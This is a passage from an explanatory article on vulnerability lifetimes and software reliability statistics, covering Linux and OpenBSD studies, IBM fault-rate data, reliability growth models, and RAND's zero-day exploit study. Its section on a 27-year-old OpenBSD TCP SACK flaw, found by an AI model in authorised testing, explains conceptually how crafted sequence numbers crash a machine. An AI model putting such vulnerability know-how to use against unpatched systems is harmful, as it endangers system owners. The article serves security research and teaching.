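The 2026 Linux figure is high because Przymus, Weiner and colleagues counted each vulnerability once for every kernel version it affected. Kernel developers maintain several older branches alongside the newest version, so 6,464 vulnerabilities produced 32,857 observations with usable dates. Old flaws were counted more often because they usually affect more versions than recent ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues counted each Linux vulnerability once and found a median of 1,364 days.

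Official disclosure dates would be a poor substitute for fix dates. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined vulnerabilities that left traces on GitHub at least a year before they appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a sample of 94, developers typically took 9 days to write a patch, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The most common reason for the delay was that nobody had reported the flaw to the database sooner.

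### What predicts a long lifetime

The project makes the clearest difference, and code age is probably part of the reason. The evidence on other factors is weaker.

Li and Paxson found that lifetimes varied widely by type of flaw. The median was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, and 781 days for buffer overflows. Iannone and colleagues also found that flaws in checking input disappeared sooner than most, and suggest this is because developers have better tools for finding such flaws.

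Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that average lifetimes differed between vulnerability types, but the differences were no longer statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox individually. Coding errors such as infinite loops and divisions by zero had the longest average lifetime overall but the shortest in Firefox. The overall ranking therefore partly reflected how common each type was in each project.

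Li and Paxson report that balancing their data across projects did not change their result. The two findings may be compatible, since none of the 11 projects is a web application, where SQL injection is a typical problem. Small differences are also hard to detect with such rough dates. In Linux, flaws involving simultaneous operations, such as race conditions, had the longest average lifetime, at 5.2 years, compared with 4.2 years for input-checking flaws. That difference could be due to chance, but race conditions also lasted unusually long in Qu's much larger collection of Linux bugs.

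The effect of programming language is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of software people write in it. Iannone and colleagues found longer lifetimes in C projects, but many of those vulnerabilities were in Linux. In the 2023 study by Przymus and colleagues, the median repair took 56 days in languages where programmers manage memory themselves and 27 days in languages that do it for them. Repairs also took longer in projects with more than 1,000 contributors than in smaller ones. Even the strongest predictors in that study were weak. Using them to guess which of two vulnerabilities took longer to repair would give the right answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

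A vulnerability's severity barely predicts its lifetime. Li and Paxson found a correlation of −0.06 between the two, and Przymus, Weiner and colleagues found practically none. This is not very surprising, because nobody can prioritize a severe flaw before finding it. The Linux result is a weak test, since more than 95% of the kernel vulnerabilities with severity data had the same ratings for how an attack works.

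Przymus, Weiner and colleagues found a median vulnerability lifetime of 1,112 days in the newest kernel branch they studied, 6.12, and 2,677 days in the oldest, 5.4. They conclude that developers fix newer kernels sooner. But flaws in branch 5.4 would be older on average even if every fix reached all branches on the same day, because that branch dates from 2019 and lacks most of the code added since, along with the flaws in that code.

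Alexopoulos and colleagues could not detect that better testing had shortened vulnerability lifetimes in Linux. They expected average lifetimes to rise while modern fuzzers cleared the backlog of old memory errors, and then to fall. Instead, the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities followed the same trend as the rest. One possible reason is that most bugs found by fuzzers never receive a CVE number. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by syzkaller, and most were missing from the data. In a 2024 discussion on Chromium's memory-safety mailing list, a developer proposed repeating the study with all of Chrome's security bugs, which might show more clearly what fuzzers achieve.

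## IBM's mainframe software: rare faults and failure-free running

The open-source studies measure hidden lifetimes in calendar time, because nobody knows how much people have run each version of Linux or OpenSSL. If a defect took ten years to surface, its trigger may be very rare, or the code may hardly have run. IBM was better placed with its mainframe software. It charged customers by machine usage, so it had figures for running time to set beside the failure reports. That is why a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM is one of the few to include usage data, according to Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*

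### Defects that strike once in 5,000 years

Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for defects that had not yet troubled them. The study, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, drew on several years of failure reports for nine widely used products, such as the operating system MVS and the database system IMS. (Reliability engineers usually call defects "faults".)

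If customers hit a defect 20 times in 10,000 years of combined running, a fair estimate of its rate is one failure per 500 years. A defect that turned up only once in that time could have almost any low rate, though. Adams modelled failures as random events in running time, with a characteristic rate for each defect, and estimated how those rates were spread across a product's defects. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint the results in eight groups. These are the averages for the nine products:

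| Mean running time before one user hits the defect | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each group's share of defects divided by its mean time, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the defects but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent groups cause 53.7% of the failures with 1.4% of the defects. The proportions varied little between products, with the rarest group holding between 31.2% and 34.3% of the defects in each.

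A single customer had little chance of finding most of these defects. A user who runs a product for five years has a 0.1% chance of hitting a given 5,000-year defect. If 1,000 installations each run for five years, they accumulate 5,000 years of use, and the chance that at least one hits the defect is 63%. This holds only if the installations use the product differently, because machines that process identical data in the same way repeat the same test.

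By the same arithmetic, the table probably understates the share of rare defects. A defect that causes a failure once in 50,000 years has only a 10% chance of showing up in 5,000 years of combined running, so IBM's records would omit most defects of that kind. Jones also warns that Adams's data set is tiny, though it is one of the few that are public.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from a small number of frequent defects, which customers find early in a product's life. Once the code had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to repair defects only after they caused trouble, because a fix can introduce a new defect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite Adams for the stronger claim that some large systems eventually reach a stage where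 another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Reliability growth models

As people find and fix defects, failures become less frequent. A reliability growth model is a formula that estimates remaining defects or future failures from the timing of past ones. Jelinski and Moranda's, from 1972, is among the simplest. It starts with N defects, each with the same discovery rate φ, and treats every repair as immediate and perfect. After k repairs, the program's failure rate is

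φ × (N − k),

so every repair lowers the rate by the same amount.

Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 gives the expected number of defects found by time t as

a × (1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the expected number that people will ever find and b is the discovery rate of each. On average the two models give the same curve if a equals N and b equals φ. It is also the curve of the invented team in the first section, whose defects had a discovery rate of one quarter per year.

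Suppose a team finds 60 defects in the first 10 weeks of running a program and 84 by the end of week 20. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the second count divided by the first is 1 + e^(−10b). Here the ratio is 84 / 60 = 1.4, so e^(−10b) is 0.4 and b is about 0.092 per week. Then a is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The team would conclude that 16 defects remain, that the program now fails about 1.5 times a week, and that the next 10 weeks will reveal 9.6 more defects.

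Now suppose the program really began with 375 defects of two kinds. Fifty-five were easy, with an 80% chance of discovery in any ten weeks, and 320 were hard, with a 5% chance. In the first ten weeks the team would expect to find 44 easy defects and 16 hard ones, which makes 60. By week 20 the expected total is 84. The data are the same as before, but the program is in a very different state:

| | Fitted model | Actual mixture |
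|---|---|---|
| Found by week 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Found by week 20 | 84 | 84 |
| Failures per week after week 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Found in weeks 21 to 30 | 9.6 | 16.2 |
| Remaining after week 20 | 16 | 291 |

By week 30 the team has found 100 defects, the total the model had estimated, but about 275 remain. The estimate of remaining defects was too low by a factor of 18. The estimate of the current failure rate was only about a fifth too low, because that rate depends mostly on defects that cause failures often enough to be observed.

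Defects that cause frequent failures tend to surface first, so early repairs lower the failure rate a lot and later ones hardly at all. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reproduces data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan that show this pattern. As the experimenters removed bugs from one program, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 10.7%, then to 0.26%, 0.21%, 0.12% and 0.08%. The first drop was 87 percentage points and the last was 0.04. Under the Jelinski–Moranda model, which assumes that all defects have equal discovery rates, the drops would have been equal.

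Some growth models allow faults to have unequal rates, and Littlewood and Strigini consider growth models useful for modest goals. No single model is accurate in every case, but engineers can compare several models' past predictions for a product to learn which to trust. Better models cannot make up for a shortage of failure data, though. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost 12-fold. The running time needed to reach a given mean therefore grew from 22 times that mean to 70 times.

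Butler and Finelli also used a growth model to estimate how much debugging the program in Nagel and Skrivan's experiment would need before it could control an aircraft with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They assumed that each repair would keep cutting the failure rate by the same factor, about four. The team would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

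### What a clean record supports

Often a program has run for T hours without failing, so there are no failures to fit a model to. Its owner wants to use that record to estimate how likely the program is to fail in the next t hours.

Assume that the program fails at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance of T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who had no idea of λ beforehand and treated all values as equally plausible. After the clean run, this observer should weight each value by the chance it gave to that run. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are T × e^(−λT). The chance of another t clean hours is the average of e^(−λt) under those weights:

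∫ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t),

with the integral running from zero to infinity.

If t equals T, the answer is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000:

| Next stretch of running | Chance of no failure, after 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99% |
| 100 hours | 91% |
| 1,000 hours | 50% |
| 10,000 hours | 9% |
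| 1,000,000 hours | 0.1% |

Classical statistical methods, which don't use prior beliefs, don't support a stronger conclusion. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they give 95% confidence only that the mean time to failure is at least 334 hours.

Safety engineers often need far more than this. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If that means an even chance of running for the next billion hours without failure, the formula requires a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years on one machine. After one failure-free year, the chance of a billion more failure-free hours is about 1 in 114,000.

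A fleet accumulates hours faster, but still too slowly to show that the required failure rate has been met. Littlewood and Strigini mention that at this rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million hours of flying. Even if the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, the chance of another billion hours without one would be only 9%.

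Engineers know how carefully they built the program, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that the assumption of complete ignorance is rather unrealistic. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe before testing in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure. In their example, this person must already have put the chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

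A developer's earlier successes could justify some of that belief, but the same arithmetic limits how much. If all n previous products met the requirement, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For ten products, that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

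Engineers also hope to get high reliability by combining several programs of modest reliability. Separate teams write three versions, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any two should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would then rate the system about 300 times safer than it is. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

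Under the formula, programs that seldom have to act can need less testing time. The evidence for reliability is the number of representative inputs a program has handled, and hours are only a convenient measure of that number. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day in service and testers can feed it ten a second, testing could demonstrate aircraft-level reliability in about 16 months. Flight control software processes at least ten inputs a second in service, so its testers can't save time this way.

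Regulators have therefore avoided relying on such numbers. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors and prescribes good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines from 1991 advised against assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks. This pushes designers towards separate backup systems.

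### Ordinary users and attackers

Most software does not need to be as reliable as aircraft software. The owner of a photo-album program can tolerate a crash every few years, and a long record without failures is good evidence that the program is that reliable. Ten years without a failure give a 95% chance of another six months without one. They also make it unlikely that the program still has many of the frequent defects that caused most failures at IBM, at least if the owner keeps using it in the same way.

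Pooled records are stronger still. Cobb and Mills describe the software in an IBM typewriter, the Wheelwriter, which had millions of users over more than six years without a single reported failure. Suppose, conservatively, that this amounts to one million years of use. The chance that a particular user sees a failure in the next year is then about one in a million. For the manufacturer the outlook is different, because the chance that a million users all get through the next year is only 50%. (Users don't report every failure, so both figures are somewhat optimistic.)

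Cobb and Mills use Adams's table to argue that testers should choose inputs in the proportions in which users will supply them, instead of trying to exercise every path through the code. Testing by expected use finds frequent defects first, and they calculate that each resulting fix improves reliability 21 times as much as a fix found by path testing. The figures in their own table give a ratio of about 30, so they seem to have left out a division.

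All of this depends on the future resembling the past. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Peter Ladkin, whom Jones quotes, gives the example of the year 2000. Testers could learn nothing from statistical tests before that date about how a system would run after it, unless they had simulated the later dates.

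The failure rates in Adams's table are averages over the inputs that customers happened to supply. They don't apply to an attacker, who looks for an input that triggers the defect and supplies it as often as it is useful. If a program mishandles exactly one of the 18 billion billion possible values of an eight-byte field, random inputs at ten a second would take 58 billion years, on average, to hit it. Someone who notices the mistake while reading the code can send that value the same day.

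A defect that affects an ordinary user once in 5,000 years can therefore be as dangerous as one that appears every month, if an attacker can reach it and gain something from it. Many defects don't meet those conditions, and plenty of crashes are useless to an attacker. But a record of failure-free running can't show which defects are harmless, because ordinary users trigger neither kind. In the photo-album program, years of use with short captions gave no evidence of how the program would handle a specially built long one.

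A large group of users also loses the protection of rarity when an attacker can trigger a defect deliberately. When a rare defect causes a failure by chance, it affects one installation, and the others can install a fix before it affects them. An attacker with a working exploit can use it on thousands of installations in a day. Adams's advice to wait for trouble before repairing old code made sense for accidental failures, but following it for a known vulnerability would leave every customer exposed.

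Judging a program's resistance to attack requires knowing how hard capable people have searched it for vulnerabilities, and running time is a poor measure of that. The dates when people found vulnerabilities are more relevant, and researchers have fitted reliability growth models to those dates for the operating system OpenBSD.

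## OpenBSD: does old code become safer?

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have prioritized security since the 1990s. If finding and fixing vulnerabilities can make old code safer, the effect should be visible there. Researchers looked for this effect because an earlier study of other systems had found no clear sign of it.

### Rescorla's case against finding vulnerabilities

When someone reports a vulnerability and the software's maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), compared the cost of the resulting attacks with the cost of saying nothing. Silence does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw. Then there is a period of secret attacks, followed by the same public attacks that a report would have caused. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the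 expected damage only if

p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage,

where p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must be above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find vulnerabilities in no particular order. This means p can't be higher than the share of a program's vulnerabilities that people find during its life. If that share is large, fewer vulnerabilities remain as the program ages, so reports become rarer. If reports keep coming at the same rate, the program must contain far more vulnerabilities than people find, so p is small and each fix barely changes the number left. Rescorla deliberately made several other assumptions that favoured disclosure, including that only attackers rediscover flaws and that fixes never introduce new ones.

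Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003 to count reports per quarter for Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Neither linear nor exponential fits showed a significant decline for any of them. For Solaris, the exponential fit gave a mean lifetime of about 12 years, with a standard error of almost 9 years. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they entered the software. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

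Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. This is weaker than showing that the rate is constant, since random variation in only 39 or 51 reports can easily hide a real decline. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), also found faults in the data. ICAT's publication dates could be months off, and it lacked many flaws from before September 1999. Its entries often named only recent versions of a program, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment concedes that this last error should have made the supply of flaws seem to shrink faster, so it can't explain why Rescorla found no decline.

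### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with better dates. They started with OpenBSD 2.3, released on 19 May 1998, and followed it for 7.5 years and fifteen versions, up to 3.7. They chose OpenBSD partly because if its careful developers had made no measurable progress, less careful projects presumably hadn't either.

For their 2006 paper "Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?", Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter compiled 140 vulnerabilities from OpenBSD's security page and four public databases. They read older versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared, and chose the earliest possible date when the origin was in doubt. They measured a vulnerability's lifetime from the release of the first OpenBSD version containing it to the first report or attempted repair, whichever came earlier. They counted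 closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one vulnerability.

Ozment and Schechter call the code and flaws that were already in version 2.3 "foundational". At least 61% of the lines in version 3.7 were foundational and had not changed since 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were foundational. The two percentages are close, which suggests that the old code accounted for most of these vulnerabilities mainly because it made up most of the system.

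The match is partly a coincidence, though, because people had the full 7.5 years to find foundational flaws and less time to find newer ones. A fairer comparison uses only the first four years after each version's release. In that time people reported 5.8 vulnerabilities per million lines of foundational code. For the seven later versions that were at least four years old, the combined rate was 6.2 per million new or changed lines. By this measure, code added after 1998 was no safer than the code already there.

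Half of the reported foundational vulnerabilities took more than 961 days (2.6 years) to be discovered. That figure is a lower bound because it excludes vulnerabilities not yet discovered when the study ended. The count also starts in May 1998, so it omits the years that older flaws had already been in the code.

### A falling report rate

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 (95% confidence interval 43 to 73) in the first half of the study to 28 (18 to 38) in the second half.

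Ozment and Schechter also applied the Laplace test, which Rescorla had used. If reports arrive at a constant average rate, their dates should average out near the middle of the study. For n reports over a period T, the test calculates

u = (average date − T/2) / (T / √(12n)),

and a value below −1.96 indicates a decline with 95% confidence. Spreading the 58 and 28 reports evenly over their halves puts the average date 41% of the way through the study, which makes u about −2.8. In the actual sequence of dates, signs of a decline appeared by the end of the fourth year, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth. A study that stopped after three years would have missed it, and Rescorla had less than four years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat.

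Ozment and Schechter then tried seven reliability growth models of the kind that engineers use for ordinary failures. Only one both fitted the data and predicted each next report acceptably from the earlier ones. This was Musa's logarithmic model, in which the rate of reports after time t is

λ₀ / (1 + kt),

where λ₀ is the starting rate and k controls how fast it falls. The fitted rate fell from one report every 20 days in 1998 to one every 42 days in 2005. The decline also slows down over time. If the curve held, halving the rate again would take another 14 years or so.

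They used this model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities. That would mean a total of about 129, with 42 still in the code, and a true median lifetime of more than four years. The percentage is doubtful because Musa's model in its standard form has no upper limit on the number of failures, but the evidence that reports became rarer doesn't depend on that percentage.

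### Fewer flaws or less searching

A falling report rate may only mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not tell how many people had examined OpenBSD, how long they had spent, or how skilled they were.

During the first eight versions, which covered about four years, people reported 58 foundational vulnerabilities and 22 in newer code. During the last seven, which covered about three and a half years, they reported 29 foundational vulnerabilities and 31 in newer code. The rise in reports about newer code is partial evidence that people hadn't simply lost interest in OpenBSD, because a loss of interest should have reduced both counts.

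A general loss of interest is an unlikely explanation for the decline, but a shift of attention within OpenBSD could account for some of it. By the end, there was much more newer code to search, and some of it was security software such as OpenSSL, which attracts people who look for vulnerabilities. They may have moved from the old code to the new.

### The S-shaped curve

Models made specifically for vulnerabilities try to include changes in attention. In the best-known one, which Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed in 2005, people find few vulnerabilities at first because they don't know the program well and it has few users. Reports speed up as it becomes popular, and slow down again when the remaining flaws are scarce or people move on to newer software. If Ω is the number found so far, the rate of discovery is

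A × Ω × (B − Ω).

The factor Ω stands in for growing attention, and B − Ω is the number still to be found. Solving this equation gives an S-shaped curve:

Ω(t) = B / (1 + B × C × e^(−A×B×t)).

B is the total number of vulnerabilities that people will ever find, and A sets how quickly they find them. C sets the starting point, since B × C is the ratio of unfound to found vulnerabilities at time zero. B can be much lower than the number of flaws in the program, because the curve also levels off when people stop looking.

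Ozment and Schechter's counts by version are enough to try the model on OpenBSD's foundational code. People had reported 39 vulnerabilities after 2.5 years, 72 after 5 years and 87 after 7.5 years. The S-curve through those three points has B ≈ 92, A ≈ 0.0069 and C ≈ 0.072, with time in years. It describes the past well, staying within about five vulnerabilities of the actual total from the first anniversary on.

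Its forecasts are much worse. A curve drawn after 4.5 years, through totals of 22, 51 and 66, would have had a ceiling of 70. Half a year later the total was 72, and by the end of the study it was 87. (Fitting every data point instead of three would change that ceiling somewhat.) The final curve also predicts that only five foundational vulnerabilities remain, while Musa's model predicts 42, although both fit the reports reasonably closely.

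An S-curve's ceiling depends on how sharply reports slow down, but a few quiet months can look like the start of the final plateau.

### OpenBSD and Firefox up to 2020

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities from 44 OpenBSD versions, along with 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 114 were found after the 2006 study's data ended, or about 8 a year, compared with about 20 a year before.

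Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenBSD and Firefox both became more secure over time. They measured known vulnerabilities per line of code in each version, and in OpenBSD this density fell with almost every release. Firefox showed a similar pattern.

Censoring explains some of that decline, since people had 22 years to search the 1998 version but only months to search the 2020 one. Shi and colleagues mention this problem for the last few releases. It probably affects earlier releases too, since a tenth of their OpenBSD vulnerabilities took more than seven years to fix. The drop from 20 reports a year to 8 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how long people have had to search the latest versions, but it may also reflect less effort spent searching. For about 18 months, from late 2011 to spring 2013, people found hardly any OpenBSD vulnerabilities, and then reports resumed.

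The density of vulnerabilities in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. If so, any improvement came from repairing old code rather than making fewer mistakes in new code. This agrees with the four-year comparison in the 2006 data.

The median lifetime of OpenBSD vulnerabilities in this study was 477 days, about half the 2006 figure, but the two are not comparable. Shi and colleagues traced the lines changed by each patch, rather than reading the old code, and took the most recent date they found, much like the SZZ variant that keeps only the latest candidate. One patch deleted a faulty function of 64 lines, of which 63 traced back to version 6.2 and one to version 4.5. The flaw's lifetime differs by about eight and a half years depending on which version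 is used. The earliest and latest candidate versions were the same for only 38% of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities.

Vulnerabilities in Firefox had a median lifetime of 308 days, but Firefox had roughly ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line. Firefox has many more users, and Mozilla pays people who report security flaws, so its vulnerabilities probably get found sooner and in larger numbers. The higher density therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its code is ten times worse. A program that few people examine can have both few known flaws per line and long vulnerability lifetimes.

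### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's TCP code

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system. The oldest vulnerability that Anthropic's researchers described was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could use this vulnerability to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections.

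TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver confirms which ones have arrived. Originally, a receiver could only confirm that everything up to a certain byte had arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets it also confirm later ranges. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the sender can record a gap from 11 to 14 and resend only that part. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When a new confirmation comes in, it removes the gaps that have been filled and adds a new one at the end of the list if necessary.

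The code checked that the end of a confirmed range was plausible but didn't check the start. Usually this did no harm, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. But if a single confirmation removed the only gap in the list and also required a new one, the program would try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed. This combination seemed impossible, because the range had to start at or before the beginning of the gap and also after the highest byte confirmed so far.

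Both conditions can hold only because TCP's byte numbers start again from zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD therefore treats the numbers as a circle and decides which of two comes first by the shorter way round. Suppose the numbers are hours on a clock face, the gap starts at 1, and the highest confirmed byte is at 3. An attacker sends a range that starts at 8. The shorter way from 1 to 8 is five hours backwards, so 8 counts as earlier than 1. The shorter way from 3 to 8 is five hours forwards, so 8 also counts as later than 3. Both conditions hold, so the program writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes.

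Genuine confirmations are never that far away, so ordinary traffic did not expose the problem. A random test would have to send a number roughly half the circle away at the right point in a connection. OpenBSD (2026), the patch of 25 March 2026, added the missing check on the start of the range and a second check that the last gap in the list still exists. A comment in the old code stated that it always did.

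People had looked at this code before. In August 1999, OpenBSD's developers added more checks on the list of gaps and corrected a mistake in the arithmetic of the byte numbers. *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (Plevinsky and Vainshtein, 2019) reported a different vulnerability in the same function. An attacker could make the list of gaps so long that searching it overloaded the processor, so OpenBSD limited the list to 128 entries. The security company Check Point published an excerpt of the function with that finding, including the lines that crash and the mistaken comment, but the flaw remained for more than six years afterward.

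Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview the source code and a running copy of the program in an isolated environment, and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, with the most promising files first. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the TCP flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

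The flaw was less serious than some headlines suggested, because an attacker could use it to crash a machine but not to take it over. Plura writes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that probably nobody ever exploited it, and that OpenBSD classed the patch as a reliability fix. Ozment and Schechter would still have counted it if it appeared in the databases they used, because they did not exclude minor vulnerabilities.

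### What the find changes

The TCP flaw is newer than the 2006 study's foundational code, which had to be present in version 2.3, from May 1998. OpenBSD's developers added SACK that November, and the change list for version 2.5 describes it as new and switched on by default. By Ozment and Schechter's rule, the flaw dates from version 2.5 in 1999 and lasted almost 27 years.

By 2005, people had already reported six vulnerabilities in the 280,000 lines that were new or changed in version 2.5, the second-highest density of any version in the data. Half of those reported in the version's first six years had been reported within 445 days. Someone looking at this record in 2005 could reasonably have thought that most of the version's problems had been found.

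Argus' *A 27-Year-Old Authentication Bypass in OpenBSD's PPP Stack* describes another flaw of about the same age, a faulty password check in code for dial-up-style connections. The developers imported that code in July 1999, after the foundational layer, so this flaw, like the first, cannot count as a missed foundational vulnerability. Both flaws do show that code nearly as old as that layer, in a system known for careful review, still had serious mistakes.

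Finding one 27-year-old TCP flaw doesn't refute the claim that reports of old vulnerabilities became rarer, because late discoveries can still happen when the rate is falling. How surprising the flaw is depends on the curve. Under the exponential curve that fitted the 11 open-source projects, with a mean of 4.1 years, only about one vulnerability in 700 would stay hidden that long. Under Musa's curve, after 27 years people would still be reporting three or four foundational vulnerabilities a year. The flaw fits better with Musa's curve, under which old code improves slowly but always has some flaws left.

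Repairs also make the code better, as long as they don't introduce new vulnerabilities. Fixing the TCP flaw in March 2026 removed one way to crash OpenBSD, and earlier repairs removed the 263 vulnerabilities on Shi and colleagues' list. But the TCP flaw weakens the inference that few vulnerabilities remain because people are finding few. The methods in use when reports slowed had missed this flaw, even when experts were studying the function that contained it.

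The several dozen other findings could be better evidence of how much remains to be found than the single famous one, but Carlini and colleagues do not give their ages or say how many are vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched, whereas Carlini and colleagues did a fixed amount of searching, with a thousand runs of a known model at a known cost. If someone repeated those runs after OpenBSD had repaired everything they found, the number of new findings would directly measure whether the old code had become harder to break, at least for that model.

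## A private collection of zero-day exploits

The OpenBSD records contain only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. In a 2017 study at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Ablon and Bogart could also count vulnerabilities that one group had found and kept secret. Most of these were in commercial software whose source code outsiders can't read, so the methods researchers use on Linux or OpenSSL would not have worked.

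### The group and its exploits

Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its exploits. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, not counting some 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Among the 207 exploits, 123 were for closed-source software and 74 for open-source software. They targeted products from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55 exploits), Linux (39), Apple (14) and Sun/Oracle (11).

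The dates of discovery came from the group's logs and documents. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web for reports by anyone else. They counted a flaw as public even if someone had described it only as an ordinary bug.

| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that gets updates | 66 |
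| Still secret, in software that no longer gets updates | 13 |
| Somebody else had made the flaw public | 75 |
| The group had made it public | 8 |
| A rewrite had removed the flaw from current versions | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

In this collection, 75 exploits were lost because someone else found the flaw, and 21 because programmers happened to rewrite the code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that such rewrites are usually the main cause.

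### How long the exploits lasted

The lifetime estimates use 127 exploits with known discovery dates. Other people had made 63 of them public, and 64 were still secret. Ablon and Bogart included the secret ones by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each exploit for as long as the records cover it.

Their year-by-year table shows the idea. In the first year after discovery, 26 of the 127 became public, and the records ended for 5 others that were still secret. Those 5 were under observation for only part of the year, so each counts as half:

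26 / (127 − 2.5) ≈ 0.21.

About 79% therefore stayed secret for a year. Of the 96 that remained, 10 became public in the second year and the records ended for 7, so the share disclosed was 10 / (96 − 3.5) ≈ 0.11. The chance of staying secret for two years is then 0.79 × 0.89, or about 70%. The Kaplan–Meier method does the same calculation at each disclosure instead of once a year.

By this method, a quarter of the exploits became public within about 1.5 years and half within 5.1, while a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Only one exploit was still under observation after ten years, so the data provide almost no information about the longest lifetimes. The mean of 6.9 years comes from an exponential curve with a disclosure rate of 0.145 per year (1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9). Its 95% confidence interval, 5.4 to 8.8 years, assumes that the curve has the right shape. The curve fits poorly in the first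 year, when it predicts that 13.5% of exploits will become public and 21% actually did.

These lifetimes start when the group found each flaw, so the flaws themselves were older, by an amount that the records don't show.

Exploits for open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average and those for closed-source software lasted 6.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No other characteristic clearly predicted how long an exploit lasted. But the study had only 63 disclosures to divide among several categories, so it could have missed quite large differences.

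### What the 5.7% figure measures

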